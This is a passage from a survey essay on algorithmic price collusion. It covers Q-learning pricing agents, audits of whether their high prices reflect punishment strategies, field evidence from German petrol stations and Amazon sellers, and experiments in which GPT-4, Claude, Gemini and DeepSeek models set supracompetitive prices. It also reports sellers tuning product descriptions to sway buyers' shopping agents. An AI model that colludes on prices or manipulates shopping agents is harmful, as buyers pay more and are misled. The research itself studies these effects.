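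A firm might also prefer a different program. den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a no-regret algorithm that learns only from the profit it earns at the price it charges. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two firms using Q-learning each had a profit gain of 49% over the period that mattered to them. A firm that switched to Exp3 raised its own profit gain to 62% and cut its rival's to 26%.

Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that learning was slow. They suggested that firms could train agents in a simulation before using them, and tested this by pairing trained agents that had not learned together. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time. That recovery still took thousands of periods, during which firms in a real market would earn lower profits.

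The objections about time and rival programs give good reason to doubt that firms would profit from these agents, but they do not show that the agents fail to collude once they have settled. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published online in June 2026, accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only over timescales too long to matter to a firm. It adds that both firms would have to start using the same algorithm with the same settings at the same moment, which suggests an explicit agreement.

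### Prices that agents stop trying

A Q-learner updates only the entry for the price it has just charged. The economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that this rule, called asynchronous updating, can keep prices high by itself. Their agents cared only about current profit, so fear of later punishment could not explain the result.

As with Waltman and Kaymak's players, the estimate for undercutting can be out of date. Suppose one of the two disc shops tried $14 and sold nothing because its rival charged $10 that week. Later both shops charge $15. Charging $14 would now earn the first shop $500 instead of $300, but its table still contains the old result.

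With synchronous updating, the shop also calculates each week what every other price would have earned. It sees that $14 would have earned $500, so it undercuts its rival, which soon does the same. According to den Boer and colleagues, Asker and his co-authors found that prices then fell to the competitive level. The shop can calculate these earnings only if it knows its rival's price and how buyers would have responded to each price it could have charged. Where firms lack that knowledge, high prices caused by asynchronous updating could persist.

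Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributed the problem to too little exploration. In their simulated energy market, Q-learning agents that bought and sold stored energy again reached high prices. An agent explores most at the beginning, when its rival is also choosing at random. By the time the rival has settled on a strategy, the agent has almost stopped experimenting, so it may never find out that a lower price would now be more profitable. Abada and Lambin called such outcomes "seemingly collusive".

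Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because they mostly found the opposite of what it predicts, which is that more exploration should lower prices. Profits tended to be highest with extensive exploration and low learning rates, although they fell again when exploration was too extensive or learning rates were too low. With more exploration, the agents' strategies were also more often best replies to each other at the prices they usually charged.

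*Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Asker and his co-authors, distinguished random from mechanical exploration. An agent explores mechanically if, for example, the entries in its table start far too high. Each price it tries does worse than its entry, so the agent lowers that entry and tries another price, stopping only when the entries are low enough. It may try each price only a few times, while its rival is also moving from price to price. Calvano and colleagues maintained that agents with asynchronous updating still learn genuine collusion if they explore at random.

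Their 2020 results support part of this distinction. When they started the tables at high values and switched off random exploration, the agents' profits came close to the level of perfect collusion. These profits were among the highest in their results, and they came from the way of exploring that they later contrasted with genuine learning.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that agents sometimes reach supracompetitive prices where collusion is impossible or cannot be an equilibrium. They call this spurious collusion and attribute it to how, and how much, the agents explore. The two sides therefore agree that both genuine and spurious collusion exist, but disagree about which one the 2020 experiment produced.

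### Estimates that move together

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain mathematically how agents without memory can keep cooperating. In their example, two players each have $2 and can put it into a shared pool, which is multiplied by g, a number between 1 and 2, and then split equally. If g is 1.8, each player ends up with $3.60 when both contribute and $2 when neither does. If only one contributes, that player gets $1.80 and the other $3.80. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

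Suppose both players use Q-learning and are contributing. Each estimates the value of contributing from periods in which the other contributed too. Occasionally one experiments by keeping the money and gets $3.80, so its estimate for keeping slowly rises. Eventually it prefers to keep the money every time. The other player now gets only $1.80 by contributing and soon stops as well.

Both then get $2. Because they keep the money in nearly every period, their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely contribute, so their estimates for contributing hardly change and still reflect the good periods. Both soon go back to contributing at about the same time, and the cycle starts again. Their mistakes coincide because each player learns from payoffs that depend on both players' actions. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Neither player rewards or punishes the other.

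For players who start with the same estimates, they prove that such cooperation is possible only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This is 67% when g is 1.8 but 18% when g is 1.2, so cooperation survives more experimentation when its payoff is higher. With g at 1.8 and 10% exploration, the paper's formulas imply that players whose estimates start high enough spend 99% of the time preferring to contribute.

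The coupling disappears if the agents update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. When neither player contributes, the estimate for contributing then falls too, so it no longer leads them to contribute again. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can sustain high prices in the pricing market studied by Asker and his co-authors, where synchronous updating eliminated high prices.

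Coupling does not easily explain the results of Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiment. Agents without memory had only modest profit gains, while those with memory came much closer to the monopoly profit. Memory therefore mattered, but this does not prove that the agents used it to punish.

### Programs that ignore their rivals

A pricing program can also reach high prices because its demand model leaves out its rivals. William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt studied programs that estimate demand as if each firm were alone in the market. Such a program may underestimate how many customers it loses when it raises its price.

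The demand formula from the 2020 experiment shows how large the error can be. If both firms charge 1.50 and one raises its price to 1.60, it loses 21% of its sales, but only 3% if its rival does the same. A program that has mostly seen prices move together will estimate that price barely affects sales, so it will raise its price further. If its rival makes the same error and also raises its price, both will lose few sales, and the data will seem to confirm the estimate.

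Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai found a related problem in programs that do experiment. Their sellers used an algorithm called Upper Confidence Bound, which always tries the price with the highest plausible profit. This favors prices it has rarely tried, because their profits are uncertain. Two such programs that get nearly the same results will try the same prices at the same time. They then never learn what happens when one undercuts the other, so the price that earns the most when both charge it appears to be the best price overall.

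According to Klein, this happens only when random changes in demand are small, because larger ones make the programs experiment at different times. Klein also notes that the mechanism may be fragile. The trial-and-error rule of Huck and his co-authors, like IBM's derivative followers, relies on sellers moving together, and Izquierdo and Izquierdo later found that small changes to the payoffs could stop them from doing so. Klein's own agents see their rival's price and respond to it, so they do not make this mistake.

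### The 2026 audit

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment of Calvano and colleagues with 1,024 pairs of agents. They trained each pair for two million periods, switched off learning and then tested the learned strategies.

The original results held up. Prices settled on average 67% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. When one agent was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

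They then forced an agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the other agent responded by cutting its price sharply, much as it did after a price cut. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same. A seller has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more, although a rule that punishes any change from the usual prices could still be an equilibrium.

In nine out of ten pairs of agents, prices returned to the same pattern from all 225 possible situations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the return after a price cut is not specifically a response to undercutting. This test alone does not rule out punishment, because two agents that play win-stay lose-shift also return to the high price from any situation.

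The agents did badly against a rival that really did punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each agent with a program that charged a high price until the agent undercut it, then charged the Nash price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the agents had undercut it. Whatever the agents had learned worked only with the partner they had trained with. When the researchers paired agents from different training runs, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way towards the monopoly price.

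The most important test was to calculate each agent's best possible response to its partner, allowing for any sequence of prices. This response would have raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already doing as well as they could in only one of the 1,024 pairs. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy usually lost money, but a better-planned series of prices did not.

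This seems to contradict the average loss of 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation allowed an agent to change only one price at a time, starting from its usual prices. Checking single changes proves that a strategy is a best reply only if the check covers every situation. A check that starts only from the usual prices can miss a profitable plan that begins with a loss and leads to situations the agent has rarely encountered.

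The way the agents explored makes this plausible. With the main 2020 settings, an agent whose exploration rate has fallen to 10% makes only about 25,000 random choices in the rest of the session. It makes most of them when prices are at their usual levels, so it learns what follows a single price cut but little about what follows several unusual prices in a row.

It might also explain why almost any disturbance leads to lower prices. In unfamiliar situations, an agent relies largely on what it learned while its rival was still choosing at random, and the best price against a random rival is about 1.58. An agent that charges that price after a disturbance would appear to be punishing its rival. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

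The audit covers one simulated market, and the main group of agents did not train exactly as the originals did. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs under the original rules, the possible improvement shrank to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to give a reliable average.

Q-learners do sometimes collude in the strict sense. Den Boer and colleagues and Klein also checked whether the agents' strategies were full best replies to each other, and the results vary greatly with the number of prices.

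| Study | Possible prices | Timing | Runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| den Boer and colleagues | 2 | Simultaneous | 43% |
| Klein | 7 | In turns | 67% |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 15 | Simultaneous | At most 1 in 1,024 |
| Klein | 25 | In turns | Almost none |

The studies used different settings, so the number of prices may not be the only reason for the pattern. But the pattern fits what we know about Q-learning. An agent with few prices can try everything often enough to find a real best reply, while an agent with many can settle on high prices without learning most of what its rival would do.

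### High prices without threats

High prices may have explanations other than punishment and poor learning. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms charge a high price in every situation, even after a rival undercuts them. It calls this naive collusion. Under other conditions, the firms learn to respond to undercutting with permanently low prices. The same type of algorithm can therefore lead to high prices with or without punishment.

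Arunachaleswaran and co-authors showed that prices can be high even when one seller learns well and the other makes no threats. In their model, one seller uses a no-regret algorithm, and the other then chooses its pricing rule knowing this. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) treats this mechanism as a route to high prices separate from punishment.

The disc shops illustrate the argument. A disc costs the shops $9, and a hundred buyers will each pay up to $15. Shop B ignores its rival and draws its price at random each week. It charges $15 with a probability of 37%, and otherwise a price between $11.21 and $15. Its chance of charging more than $9 + m is 2.21/m, for any m between 2.21 and 6.

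If shop A charges $9 + m, it therefore expects to earn

100 × m × 2.21/m = $221,

whatever price it picks in that range. Shop B can make $15 slightly less common or more common, and with a small enough change of the right kind, a price just below $15 becomes A's best choice. A no-regret algorithm will learn to charge it. B then wins all the buyers in the 63% of weeks when it draws a lower price, and it also earns about $221 a week. Buyers pay $13.41 on average, although neither shop ever punishes the other.

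Shop A is doing as well as it can against B's prices. Shop B could earn almost $600 in a week by charging just under A's price, but it gives up some profit now because A's algorithm would learn to charge less if B did this regularly. This resembles tacit collusion, but A deters B simply by trying to maximise its own profit.

The same numbers show why the difference between external and internal regret matters. Suppose the shops instead always charge the same price as each other, and that price varies from week to week with the probabilities above. They split the buyers, so each again earns $221 a week on average. No fixed price would have earned a shop more, so neither has external regret. But in the weeks when both charged $15, either could have nearly doubled its profit by charging $14.90, so both have internal regret. A regulator could detect this by testing for internal regret, but not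 by testing only for external regret.

### What each side counts as collusion

Much of the disagreement comes from using different definitions.

| Researchers | What they count as collusion | Their main test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calvano and colleagues | High prices that rewards and punishments keep up | Force a price cut for one period and see whether it pays |
| den Boer and colleagues | An equilibrium with rewards and punishments | Check all possible strategies, and test the algorithm against other programs |
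| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | High prices that punishment protects against every profitable deviation | Calculate the best possible response to the rival |
| Banchio and Mantegazza | High prices that learning algorithms reach together, even without punishment | Change how the agents update their estimates |

Under the strict definition used in this history, testing agents with a single forced price cut is not enough to show collusion, because an agent might still gain from a longer deviation. Calculations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that most of the high prices in the 15-price experiment are supracompetitive but not tacitly collusive in this sense. Klein's results with seven prices are better evidence of collusion because Klein also checked for longer deviations.

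Another test is to let one agent learn again while its rival's strategy stays fixed. If punishment keeps the price high, the agent should find undercutting unprofitable and keep its price up. If it had merely missed a better strategy, it should now find one. Courthoud reports in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* that retrained agents learn to exploit their rivals if the two had been colluding, but not otherwise, and therefore proposes retraining as a way to detect collusion. By the stricter definition, the same result is evidence that the agents had not been colluding, because their rivals' punishments were too weak to stop them.

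## Whether the simulated results hold for real sellers and language models

The Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues took at least 400,000 periods to settle, in a market that mostly stayed the same while they learned. A real seller loses money while its software is experimenting, and its rivals can change their programs at any time. We can therefore infer little about actual shops from the simulations unless sellers can reach high prices faster or in some other way.

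Pricing software is common. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2017 European Commission report that most online retailers tracked competitors' prices, and that two thirds of those used software to adjust their own prices in response. Much of this software does not learn. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites a survey of repricing tools for marketplace sellers in which vendors described 27% of the tools as self-learning, and 44% of providers used simpler methods such as fixed rules. These figures rely on the vendors' own descriptions, and vendors have reasons to exaggerate. Some large firms use methods close to those in the simulations. For example, researchers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba described a pricing program based on a form of Q-learning that did better than its predecessors.

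### German petrol stations

The best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Harrington names the data company a2i Systems as one supplier that many stations used. Petrol stations often change prices several times a day, so a program could plausibly set them better than a manager.

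Assad and colleagues had no published list of the stations that had bought the software, so they inferred which ones had adopted it. They looked for structural breaks, meaning sudden and lasting changes, in behaviour associated with the software, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of the breaks came around the time the software became widely available, which suggests that they reflected real adoptions.

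A second difficulty is that stations choose whether to adopt the software. A station might adopt it because nearby competition was changing, which would have changed its margins anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations. A national decision is unlikely to depend on conditions around one station, so changes in margins that follow from it are more likely to be effects of the software.

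Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software had merely estimated demand better, margins should have risen at isolated stations too. In markets with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted it. The estimated increase was 28% in a 2020 draft of the study.

This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that it learned to collude. Assad, Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that prices and margins do not show what strategy a program uses. Werner notes that the petrol programs described in the literature use neural networks fitted to existing data, and do not learn by trial and error in the market as Q-learning agents do. At least one supplier also advertised to several brands, so two neighbouring stations may have had the same software and been connected through the supplier. Clark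 and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, seem about right when they say in an article for competition lawyers that adoption "may have softened competition".

### Sellers on Amazon

Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson looked for pricing software on Amazon's marketplace in 2014 and 2015. Later accounts disagree about what the study counted. Assad, Calvano and colleagues report that bots priced more than a third of the best-selling items, whereas Werner reports that a third of the sellers of the most popular products used them. The study measured how common the software was and did not test whether it raised prices.

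Leon Musolff studied how such sellers' prices moved and found that many used simple rules to undercut the cheapest rival. Some rules also returned to a high price from time to time, apparently to lead rivals to raise theirs. This pattern resembles the price-war cycle in IBM's simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes these patterns as consistent with tacit collusion. But people chose the rules, so this is not a case of programs discovering collusion for themselves.

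Pricing software can also lower prices. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulates sellers whose learning programs set both prices and advertising bids. When buyers' search costs are high, the programs can settle on prices below the competitive level, presumably because sellers that stop outbidding one another for advertisements have lower costs to recover. Data from Amazon are consistent with this result. Where buyers' estimated search costs were higher, heavier use of algorithms was associated with lower prices than it was elsewhere.

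### Faster repricing without collusion

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay argued that prices can rise without collusion after sellers start using pricing software. According to Lee's summary of their result, all sellers' prices rise when only some of them adopt faster pricing technology.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two shops sell similar goods. A shop that adds a margin of m dollars to its cost, while its rival adds r, sells

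84 − 3m + 2r

units a week. If both set their prices at the same moment, each does best with a margin of $21 and earns $1,323. Now suppose one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other responds within minutes with whatever price earns it the most. The slow shop knows that if it cuts its price, the fast one will follow, so a cut wins fewer customers than before. It therefore raises its margin to $24, and the fast shop's best response is $22. The slow shop now earns $1,344 and the fast one $1,452.

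Buyers pay more, although neither shop has passed up a profitable price cut or punished the other. Both margins are also far below the $42 that would maximise the shops' joint profit. In IBM's simulated arms race, by contrast, speed mainly moved profit from slow sellers to fast ones. Those sellers offered identical goods, and the slow ones did not anticipate how the fast one would respond.

The German result does not fit this explanation well. The difference in speed between neighbouring stations is greatest when only one has the software, and margins did not rise in those cases.

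### Learning agents compared with people

Learning programs that collude harm buyers only to the extent that they collude more than the people they replace. Werner tested this with 313 participants and a simple market. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is no more than 4. Sellers have no costs and choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive benchmark is 1 and the monopoly price is 4. Participants played three games, each with new opponents, and each game had a 5% chance of ending after every round.

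| Sellers | Average price with two sellers | Average price with three sellers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People only | 2.48 | 1.86 |
| One Q-learning agent, the rest people | 2.61 | 1.32 |
| Two agents and one person | – | 2.48 |
| Agents only | 3.97 | 2.26 |

Two agents came very close to the monopoly price, and no pair of people matched them on average. With three sellers, the agents' advantage disappeared as people gained experience. Groups of three people averaged 1.57 in their first game and 2.40 in their third, when they no longer differed significantly from the agents.

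A single agent made little difference to prices against one person and seems to have lowered them against two. The agent that Werner chose for these mixed markets played a version of win-stay lose-shift. It charged 4 if everyone had charged 4 or everyone had charged 1 in the last round, and 1 otherwise. Two people and an agent rarely all charge the same price, so the agent probably spent much of its time charging 1 to punish them.

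The comparison favours the agents in that Werner trained them with 10,000 combinations of settings and used the one that performed best. With the settings chosen for two sellers, an agent still picks prices at random 1% of the time after about 460 million rounds, whereas the people played 53 rounds in all. Werner accepts that Q-learning is usually too slow to train in a live market and assumes that a firm would first train its agent in a simulation, as in the experiment. The agents then competed against people they had never trained with, and those markets were no more collusive than markets of people alone, except when two of three sellers were agents.

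*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a less alarming result with more ordinary settings. It compares people with agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying both the reward for cooperating and the discount factor. With the settings that Calvano and colleagues had used, people cooperated more than the agents in all 12 versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. In one version, people cooperated about 60% of the time and the agents less than 1%.

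When the agents explored much more, they overtook people, but by only two to four percentage points and only in the two versions where cooperation was easiest to sustain. Werner's two-seller agents also explored for an extremely long time, in a market with the same high discount factor, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Q-learning agents can collude more successfully than people if they have few rivals and explore for a very long time.

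### Language models that set prices

A language model does not need this practice because it has already learned from a huge amount of text, and a seller can tell it in ordinary words to set a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

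Each seller had its own copy of the model, which set a price in each of 300 periods. The copy received its cost and a maximum price, but not the demand formula or any indication that its rival was a program. Before each decision, it also received up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, along with notes it had written for itself in the previous period. The copies could not communicate except through their prices.

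Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. In both, they told the model to make maximising the user's long-run profit its top priority and to explore many pricing strategies. In the first, they added only that it should avoid actions "which undermine profitability". In the second, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

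Prices were above the competitive level with both sets. With the second set, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the sellers gained about 55% of the extra profit a monopolist could make. With the first, prices were clearly higher than with the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the maximum. At one price change every five minutes, the models' 300 periods would have taken 25 hours, compared with nearly four years for the fastest Q-learning agents.

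The difference between the instructions was not a matter of information. When Fish and colleagues asked models with the first set whether a lower price than a competitor's would typically sell more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20. The high prices also survived several changes to the experiment:

- Random changes in demand, or one seller having a better product, did not remove them.
- When the sellers had different instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price. The one with the more aggressive instructions charged less and earned more.
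- Telling the models that earlier profit is better than later profit made almost no difference. The average price was 1.685, although a rational seller that cares less about the future has more reason to undercut.
- With GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model when they repeated the test in February 2026, prices under the first set of instructions averaged 1.79.

### Whether the models fear a price war

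Because the models write down their plans, researchers can look for the reasons behind their prices. Of the 239 sentences in GPT-4's plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such statements affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the experiment, replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes and let it choose a price again. On average it charged 0.039 more than it originally had. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, it charged 0.038 less. They deleted the other notes in both tests, so the deletion cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

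This is closer to evidence of fear, or of something that works like fear, than any result from Q-learning, but the effect is small. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences were about price wars.

The models' actual responses to each other were weak too. Under the first set of instructions, a seller whose rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period charged about 1 cent less itself. Its own prices also tended to persist, so if the rival kept its price down, the response would grow to about 2 cents. Given this market's demand formula, a response of that size makes undercutting unprofitable only up to a price of about 1.56, and the sellers were charging much more than that. Either they would have reacted more harshly to a large price cut than to the small changes in the data, or they were passing up profitable cuts. In the second case, much of the high pricing was supracompetitive but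 not tacitly collusive in the strict sense.

A seller that wants to stay within the law would not easily notice any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. The risk may be greater when models can communicate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs in which language models colluded explicitly through other channels.

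### Markets with different models

Competing shops may well use models from different companies. Lee tested this case in September 2026 with four sellers and four models: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The instructions resembled the first set used by Fish and colleagues and did not mention undercutting. Lee ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives the profit gain, using Calvano and colleagues' measure.

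| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs in which prices settled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 |
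| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 |

The GPT sellers earned less than competitive profits because they charged too much. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, more than a cartel would charge, and many buyers bought nothing. A regulator that looked only at profits would miss these high prices.

The Gemini and Claude results look more like collusion, but they come from the sellers' starting prices and how little they changed them later. Gemini started at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing. In four of the Gemini runs they settled at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini seller, that seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. Claude sellers did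 so 18% of the time.

Undercutting would therefore often have raised a seller's profit. At the monopoly price each seller earns 0.20, but one that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others keep theirs earns 0.34. In markets with Gemini, DeepSeek charged 1.79 to Gemini's 1.85 and earned more in 14 of the 20 runs. Lee compares this to price leadership, in which the seller that keeps its price high earns less than those that follow just below it. The high prices seem to depend more on where the models happened to start and stop than on any threat of retaliation.

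The last row is only limited evidence that a variety of models protects buyers. The profit gain was 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% across the markets with a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant. On Lee's main test, none of the effects of mixing particular models remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, though the fall in the market with one of each did on a second test. The ranking of companies probably means little, because Lee used each company's cheapest type of model with reasoning set as low as possible, and GPT-5.2 behaved quite differently in the two-seller market when its reasoning was set to high.

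Lee describes a related study in which Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors had pairs of language models choose quantities. Models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

None of these experiments involved real customers. But Fish and colleagues report that Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu, and several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI.

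### Buyers' agents return

Programs that shop for buyers have returned as well. Bichler (2026), in *Agentic markets*, gives ChatGPT's purchasing features and Google's Gemini Enterprise as examples. A shopper can describe a trip or a product loosely. The agent then searches, compares the offers and completes the purchase, whereas BargainFinder returned only a table of prices.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) renews an old hope, suggesting that buyers' agents could intensify competition because they may have lower search costs and know more about what is on offer. Bichler doubts that they will push prices down to cost, and begins with an argument by the economist Peter Diamond. If two shops both charge $10 for a disc and checking the second shop costs a buyer 5 cents, either shop can raise its price to $10.04 without losing the buyers who come to it first. The other can then do the same, and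 with any search cost above zero, the reasoning repeats until both charge the monopoly price.

An agent that read every offer would avoid this trap, but Bichler cites experiments in which agents stopped searching early or were swayed by the order of the offers. Both behaviors act like a search cost, even when looking at another offer is free. When products differ, lower search costs reduce prices in the model Bichler uses. But sellers can fill their listings with AI-written text that makes it harder to tell which product suits the buyer.

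Sellers may learn to exploit such weaknesses. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform that ranks products and sellers that write the descriptions. The platform and the sellers learned separately what sways a shopping agent. Together, their strategies harmed buyers more than twice as much as they would have if their effects had been independent. Affonso calls this tacit collusion, although it does not depend on fear of punishment. It is closer to the obfuscation that Ellison and Ellison found on Pricewatch, except that it targets the buyer's shopping agent.

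These works concern how well agents shop, but better shopping might not restrain sellers' software that punishes undercutting. In Greenwald and Kephart's market, the share of buyers who compare prices does not affect whether patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price. If prices are high only because sellers' programs have stopped experimenting, buyers' agents would make undercutting more profitable, but some seller's program would still have to try it.

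In the most relevant experiment, Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest simulated a marketplace platform that gave more exposure to sellers that had cut their prices. Assad, Calvano and colleagues, who include all three, report that such rules may help curb collusion between learning programs and can also raise the platform's profits. A shopping agent that sent its users to sellers that had just cut their prices would put similar pressure on sellers, but one that preferred the first offer on the list would not.

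## Whether the later research grew out of the shopbot work

The reference lists and literature reviews of the later works mostly suggest that lawyers and economists came to the question independently in the mid-2010s. IBM's researchers had simulated learning pricebots about twenty years before economists made algorithmic collusion a research field, but the later interest could have come from the poster price-fixing case, repricing software on Amazon, and programs that had learned to play Atari games and Go.

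### Who cites the IBM papers

In 2018 Harrington cited one IBM pricing paper, Tesauro and Kephart's 2002 study of Q-learners. He listed it in a footnote with five other works on Q-learning in price or quantity competition and did not discuss its results. He credited John Miller with the first collusion between artificial agents. Miller produced it in 1996 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a genetic algorithm that recombined the most successful strategies over many generations.

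*Algorithmic Pricing What Implications for Competition Policy?*, a 2019 survey by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, mentions the same IBM paper once, among four studies in which Q-learning programs learned to cooperate. Harrington lists all four too. One list may have come from the other, since Harrington thanks Calvano for comments and the survey cites Harrington's draft. Neither work cites Greenwald. The survey does acknowledge that economists came late, describing the debate so far as mostly between legal scholars and "especially, computer scientists".

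Calvano and the same three colleagues did not cite the IBM paper in their 2020 article on their main experiment. They used Q-learning, following Waltman and Kaymak, whose 2008 study they called "pioneering". They traced reinforcement learning in economics to a 1991 paper by W. Brian Arthur.

Later authors mostly begin their accounts of this research with the 2020 article. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) lists it first in a table of Q-learning studies with two competing sellers, although the paper also mentions Sandholm and Crites's 1996 work.

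| Work | Early work it credits | IBM pricing papers cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harrington (2018) | Miller (1996) for collusion between artificial agents; Mehra, and Ezrachi and Stucke, for the legal question | Tesauro and Kephart (2002) |
| Calvano and colleagues (2019) | Ezrachi and Stucke (2015) and Mehra (2016) for the legal warnings | Tesauro and Kephart (2002) |
| Calvano and colleagues (2020) | Waltman and Kaymak (2008) | None |
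| Carissimo and colleagues (2025) | The 2020 article, for price competition | None in the literature review |
| den Boer and colleagues (2026) | Waltman and Kaymak (2008) is the earliest Q-learning study of a market on their list | None |
| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) | The 2020 article, which they call "seminal" | None |
| Lee (2026) | The 2020 article, for the "modern literature" | None |

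The 2026 papers do cite old work where they need it. The reference list by den Boer and colleagues has almost 90 entries, including a 1975 chapter on how firms learn about demand. Lee cites a 1951 article on price leadership. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite game theory from as far back as 1971, but nothing published between 1993 and 2017.

Computer scientists had noticed IBM's work. Tarbox (2001), in *Paper by Amy Greenwald Receives IBM Award*, reports that IBM named "Shopbots and Pricebots" one of the three best papers its researchers published in 2000. Others continued this research outside IBM. Hertweck (2005), in *Examining Electronic Markets in Which Intelligent Agents Are Used for Comparison Shopping*, simulated shopbots and pricebots for a dissertation at Virginia Tech.

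IBM's researchers also read economics. Kephart and colleagues cite six economic studies of how sellers can profit when buyers find it costly to compare prices, and Kephart and Greenwald describe their shopbot model as similar in form to economists' models. But these models dealt with how buyers search for prices. The economists who studied algorithmic collusion started from the theory of cartels and repeated games.

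### Why the economists set earlier studies apart

Calvano and colleagues gave two reasons in 2020 for treating their experiment as new. The first was that earlier researchers had studied the outcomes that algorithms reached but not the strategies behind them. The second was that most had not used the standard model of collusion, in which firms repeatedly set prices at the same time and can respond to past prices. Most had used models in which two firms take turns and each keeps its price until its next turn. Calvano and colleagues objected that software can change prices very quickly, and that committing to a price may itself make coordination easier.

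IBM's Q-learners match this description of turn-taking firms, but the first objection is less fair to them. In 2000 Kephart and colleagues published graphs of the pricing rules that two competing learners had found, showing what each would charge in response to any price its rival set. They used the graphs to explain how the price wars ended. They did not run the main test used in 2020, which was to force a learner to undercut and check whether it lost money.

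Turn-taking does not fully explain why later authors leave IBM out either, because Klein's sellers also take turns. Carissimo and colleagues include Klein's study in their table and list price-war cycles as its main finding, a pattern IBM had reported for Q-learners about two decades earlier. The 2020 article refers readers to Klein for a survey of the earlier literature, so an economist who relied on the article alone would not have learned of IBM's work. Its authors knew of at least one IBM paper when they wrote their 2019 survey. They may have left that paper out of the article because of its model or to save space.

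### Questions that came up twice

Later researchers presented several questions as new or open, even though IBM had already offered answers to them. They would probably have built on those answers if their work had grown out of IBM's.

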